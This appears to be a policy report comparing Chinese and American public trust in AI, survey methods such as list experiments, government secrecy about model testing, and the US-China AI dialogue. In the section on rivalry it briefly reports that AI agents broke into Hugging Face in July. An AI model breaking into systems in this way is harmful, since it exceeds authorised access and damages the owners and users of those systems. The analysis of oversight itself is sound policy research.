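### Who answered the surveys

Online surveys in China reach an unusually educated group. In the Melbourne sample, 76 per cent of Chinese respondents had a university degree, whereas China's 2020 census found that about 15 per cent of the population had any higher education. The sample was also too urban and had too few people over 65. These biases probably raise the Chinese figures for trust, because across the whole study young people, graduates and high earners trusted AI more. They may also lower the measured Chinese demand for regulation, since high earners were less likely to consider it necessary.

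Edelman's Chinese sample may exaggerate the gap between the two countries but is unlikely to have created it. Gillespie and her colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after adjusting for age and education. As a rough check, suppose Edelman's poll missed half of Chinese adults and only 50 per cent of those people trusted AI. The national figure would fall from 87 per cent to about 69, still more than double the American one.

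### Different experiences of AI

Chinese respondents also use AI more. In the Melbourne study, 89 per cent used it at least every few months, compared with 53 per cent of Americans. Some training in AI was also more common among Chinese respondents, at 64 per cent compared with 28 per cent. According to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary for China (2025), 82 per cent of Chinese respondents had personally seen or experienced benefits from AI.

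The two publics also expect different things from AI. When Edelman asked people to choose between two predictions about generative AI, 54 per cent of Americans expected people like them to be left behind, compared with 26 per cent of Chinese respondents. Trust in AI may therefore reflect whether people fear losing a job or save time with a chatbot, rather than what they think of government oversight.

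Some of the gap has little to do with AI. Edelman's annual survey (2026) averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China scored 80 and the United States 47, a gap of 33 points, compared with 55 points for AI. Chinese respondents in the AI poll also trusted nearly every group to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, 87 per cent trusted scientists, 83 per cent chief executives and 84 per cent online influencers, compared with 53, 27 and 27 per cent in the United States. Such uniform answers in China suggest that many people were expressing general goodwill, or giving the answer they thought was expected, rather than judging each group separately.

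The gap in trust has been fairly consistent in size, but the direction of change is unclear. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) reported earlier Edelman figures of 72 per cent in China and 32 per cent in the United States. Since then, Edelman has found trust rising in China and barely moving in the United States. The Melbourne researchers, however, found that willingness to rely on AI fell in both countries between 2022 and 2024. The two surveys cover different periods and ask different questions, so neither trend is firm.

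### Fear and hidden opinion

Chinese respondents may also worry about who will see their answers. Criticising AI itself carries little risk, and 70 per cent of the Chinese sample told the Melbourne researchers that they were unsure whether to trust online content because AI might have made it. Criticising the government is riskier, and the question about safeguards falls somewhere in between, because calling the rules inadequate means criticising whoever wrote them.

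Researchers can use a list experiment to reduce this problem. Suppose they divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I drink tea every day", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same three plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". Nobody says which statements they agree with, so a person can reject the fourth without revealing it.

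If the first group averages 1.5 statements and the second 2.1, the difference is 0.6. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60 per cent of people agree with it. If 85 per cent of a third group agreed with it when asked directly, about 25 per cent of people might be hiding their real view.

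With groups of this size and typical variation in the answers, the method's estimate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The method also doesn't protect someone for whom all four statements are true, or none are, because the total reveals their answer to each one.

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments. They regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not have trusted the anonymity of the list. They also estimated that fear of repression discouraged about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

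Research in Russia gives a reason for caution about these numbers. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?*, found that Vladimir Putin looked 10 to 20 points less popular in list experiments than in ordinary polls. But when they checked the method with placebo lists, they found signs that its estimates were too low, perhaps because people count less carefully when a list is longer. The same problem could explain part of the difference in China.

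Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI governance in China. Carter and her colleagues found that Chinese respondents exaggerated their approval of the party by 20 to 40 points. If they exaggerated their approval of AI safeguards as much, the true figure would be between 49 per cent and 29 per cent, the same as the American figure, instead of 69. The exaggeration is probably smaller for AI rules than for the party, but fear could in principle account for much of the gap on safeguards. It is a weaker explanation for the gap in trust in AI products, which people can criticise more safely.

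### Does high trust mean that oversight works?

Chinese officials could cite the surveys as evidence that their system works. A citizen who knows about China's rules on chatbots and labels could reasonably feel protected, and the Melbourne results suggest that many people know about them. Forty-nine per cent of Chinese respondents were aware of AI rules in their country, compared with 11 per cent of Americans, according to KPMG's summary for the United States (2025).

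Many respondents in both countries considered the safeguards on AI adequate without knowing of any. If 69 per cent of Chinese respondents considered them adequate and only 49 per cent knew of any, then at least 20 per cent approved without knowing of one. The same subtraction gives at least 18 per cent in the United States. These people may trust the government in general, or they may be judging by the absence of visible disasters.

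The lack of visible AI disasters is weaker evidence of good governance in China than in the United States, because the Chinese press has less freedom to investigate officials and the regulator does not publish incident reports. In 2026, Chinese police found problems in some AI services but did not name them, so users had no reason to trust those services less.

Low trust is just as ambiguous. Americans may distrust their government on AI because it has done little, and the lack of a federal safety law supports that view. But they may also distrust it because they hear far more about failures than people in China do, through lawsuits, hearings and leaks. California's complaint against OpenAI probably made some readers trust both the company and its regulators less, although filing it was an act of accountability. A government that exposes failures could therefore score lower on trust in a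 survey than one that hides them.

Open criticism does not always produce distrust. Norway has a free press and competitive elections, yet most Norwegians had confidence in their government's use of AI. Half considered the safeguards adequate, compared with 29 per cent of Americans. Living in a democracy therefore does not by itself explain Americans' low trust.

Passing a law does not necessarily change opinion. The European Union's AI Act had entered into force by the time of the Melbourne survey, though its first obligations did not yet apply. People in the countries it covers were no more likely than those in other rich countries to call the rules adequate, or to know that any existed. Across all 47 countries, belief in the safeguards and confidence in institutions were the strongest predictors of trust in AI. This is a link between opinions, so it does not show that the safeguards work.

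The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that societies should aim for well-placed trust instead of simply more trust. People need evidence to place their trust well, including evidence that would count against a company or regulator. Some of that evidence supports Americans' distrust, and they can express it in elections, as the votes on data centres showed. Chinese people's trust may also be well placed, but they cannot check it against the incident reports and test results that the state holds.

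## Does rivalry between the two countries weaken public oversight?

Rivalry with China has weakened public oversight of AI in the United States, because politicians cite it to oppose new rules and officials cite national security to keep test results secret. Its effect in China is harder to see, since the state already kept most of what developers told it secret. There is little evidence for the claim by American opponents of regulation that disclosure would let China take the lead. Their case is strongest against rules that could repeatedly delay a model's training.

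### The argument in Washington

President Trump has long insisted that regulating AI would hold back American companies and help China take the lead, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His December 2025 order against state AI laws describes the United States as in a race with its adversaries. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Three months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although his company now supports parts of the FRONTIER Act.

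Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. Reports, audits and tests take up engineers' time and delay new models.
3. China demands less of this from its own companies.
4. Published safety information helps Chinese developers catch up.
5. The United States should therefore keep disclosure and regulation light.

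In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. On this view, a safety rule could make Americans less safe by narrowing the lead, even if companies followed it perfectly. But the lead does not protect the public from American models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

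### Does oversight slow developers down?

Paperwork is probably a small burden for a frontier developer. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, asked several language models how much work New York's RAISE Act would create for one company. Their estimates for the first year ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours, at most about one and a half full-time jobs. This is a poor substitute for asking the companies, and the true figure could be much higher. But even ten times the top estimate would be full-time work for only about 14 people, at companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. The leading American developers were also publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any law required them to.

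Testing models before release could narrow the American lead. According to Asia Society, the voluntary June 2026 order lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before they release it. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards. If American companies waited the full 30 days each time, Chinese rivals could gain about a month. The companies could train their next models while they waited, so the gap would not shrink by another month with every release. Delays would add up if officials repeatedly stopped training, but no American disclosure law lets them do that.

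### Does China impose less oversight?

China imposes more rules on public chatbots than the United States does. A contributor to ChinaFile counts dozens of binding and nonbinding Chinese regulatory documents on generative AI, while the United States has mostly relied on existing laws. China's rules have delayed products. CNA reports that Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its generative AI rules, then released several major ones after the rules took effect that August. Apple may have waited more than a year for the regulatory filing of its AI features.

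Chinese developers stayed fairly close to the frontier despite extensive filing requirements. This suggests a country can impose such requirements without its companies falling far behind, but the evidence is weak because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the rules. Chinese companies also face a shortage of advanced chips, which could hide any effect of regulation. The filing rules barely apply to training and internal use, so they delay products more than research.

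California's law requires more than any known Chinese rule on the internal use of AI models, so the Washington argument has some merit on this point. But an American rule could still be worthwhile without a Chinese equivalent, because Californians benefit from knowing about a dangerous model in San Francisco whether or not the Chinese government inspects models in Hangzhou.

### Would safety reports help a rival?

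A competitor would learn most from a model's design and training methods. No American law on frontier AI forces companies to publish these, and California lets them redact trade secrets. DeepSeek voluntarily published more about its models' design than OpenAI did. American officials mainly complain that Chinese companies steal technology or practise distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and neither depends on published safety reports.

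Still, rivals can learn what to work on from even a general statement. Another ChinaFile contributor says that Chinese labs all began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic identified it as the key to self-improving AI. A safety report that showed which abilities were improving fastest might have a similar effect. Companies therefore have a reason to redact some results, but only a weak one to withhold their safety plans or incident records.

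Some borrowing between the two countries would be welcome. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that a Tencent white paper referred to American tests of AI models. If Tencent copied a good test for dangerous behaviour, Americans would benefit too, because Tencent's models can affect people abroad. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, when each wanted to prevent the other's weapons from going off by accident.

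### How Chinese state media see the calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower frontier AI development. China Daily, a state newspaper, described this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook".

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI said that a halt to AI development should include Chinese companies and that outsiders should be able to verify it. This makes it less likely that a halt is a plan to exclude China, though the suspicion is understandable, because a halt would keep the leading companies ahead and most of them are American.

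Chinese officials also call for joint safeguards. Xi told Trump in November that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites Xinhua. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role, Xinhua reported. Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to closed and exclusive groups when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, according to China News Service.

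Chinese officials mostly cite the rivalry when opposing foreign proposals, while American officials also cite it when opposing domestic rules. China has kept its filing system while competing with the United States, and is writing a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, but these measures give its citizens little access to information.

### What the two governments keep secret

Under the June order, security agencies will use a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". The public cannot check whether officials have set the threshold too high. According to Asia Society, the agencies fear that a public threshold could reveal how the government attacks and defends networks. Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to pause publication of its model evaluations while they put the order into effect.

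Secret testing can have public benefits. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The agency and Anthropic also built software to detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. The public knows about the testing and the safeguard it led to, but does not see the dangerous answers.

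China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers sensitive information about economic development, science and technology as well as defence. It also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. An official could plausibly put a frontier model's test results in either category. Rivalry with the United States makes that secrecy easier to justify. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

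American rules have long forbidden officials to classify a document merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Someone who is refused a classified document can ask a judge to review the decision, though judges usually defer to security agencies. In China, the secrecy authorities themselves settle disputes over what counts as a state secret.

### Secret methods and secret decisions

The case for secrecy is much stronger for technical methods than for government decisions. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model can break into the control systems of water plants. An attacker could use a full report to do the same. But the government could tell voters that the test took place and what officials did about the result without revealing how the attack worked.

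| Information | Case for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| How the model broke in | Strong, because others could copy it | The general type of weakness, once the plants have fixed it |
| The score that triggers concern | Moderate, because it could reveal what the agencies can do | Who sets the threshold and how often they review it |
| Whether the government tested the model | Usually weak | The model's name and the date |
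| What officials advised | Weak after the danger has passed | The advice in general terms, and whether the company followed it |
| Who allowed the release | Weak | The responsible official or executive |

Information that the public needs for oversight can sometimes also help thieves. If officials announced that they had delayed a model because of its hacking ability, thieves would know which model to steal. Officials could instead publish the decision a few months later, or tell members of Congress in a closed session first. A closed session gives the public indirect control through the legislators it elects, if they have the time and expertise to question what they hear.

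Secrecy about decisions also protects officials who made bad ones. If an agency approved a model that later caused serious harm, and never disclosed that it had tested the model, nobody outside government would know to ask what the tests had found.

### The official dialogue

The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the talks took place.

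After Xi visited Washington later that month, each government issued a short statement, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for contacting each other about incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese one calls it AI. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the governments would share.

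玉渊谭天, a Chinese state broadcaster's social media account, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next round of US-China AI talks should settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could begin cooperating while the federal government moved more slowly.

The channel may need new domestic rules before it can work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. A government cannot warn its rival about an incident that its own companies have not reported. The July breach, for example, may not have met the reporting threshold in California or under China's cybersecurity rules. The talks could therefore give both countries a reason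 to demand more from developers, whereas proponents of the race argument want them to demand less.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI.

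No written statement from the summit contains that military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

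The public learned from the September statements and the accounts of the summit that the governments were talking, but not how any developer had tested its models. Some confidentiality makes sense, since a government may hesitate to admit an incident if it expects its rival to publicise the admission. The governments could still publish their definition of an incident and the number of alerts they send each year.

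### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which such talks might succeed. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and reports on new models. They read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two researchers separately rated the overlap on each subject and talked through their disagreements.

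| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity and others | Testing, outside audits, licensing or registration and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, risk assessments, legal liability and others |

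Documents from both countries treat users' lack of information as a problem, but overlap only weakly on disclosure as a remedy. The study's definition of disclosure includes reports to regulators as well as to the public, so the weak rating does not show which kind they differ on. The documents overlap moderately on audits, but the American ones favour outside evaluators for their independence, while the Chinese ones mostly treat them as an option for companies that cannot do the work themselves.

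Siddiqui and colleagues recommend government talks on testing for national-security risks and on keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Bessent has named similar aims. Both governments could make progress on these aims while telling their citizens almost nothing, because they can exchange test methods in private.

The ratings are a less reliable guide to late 2026. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. The study also left out state policies and predates California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the 2026 drafts in both countries. A new comparison that included the state laws would probably find more American support for disclosure, but Chinese negotiators deal with a federal government that has tried to override those laws.
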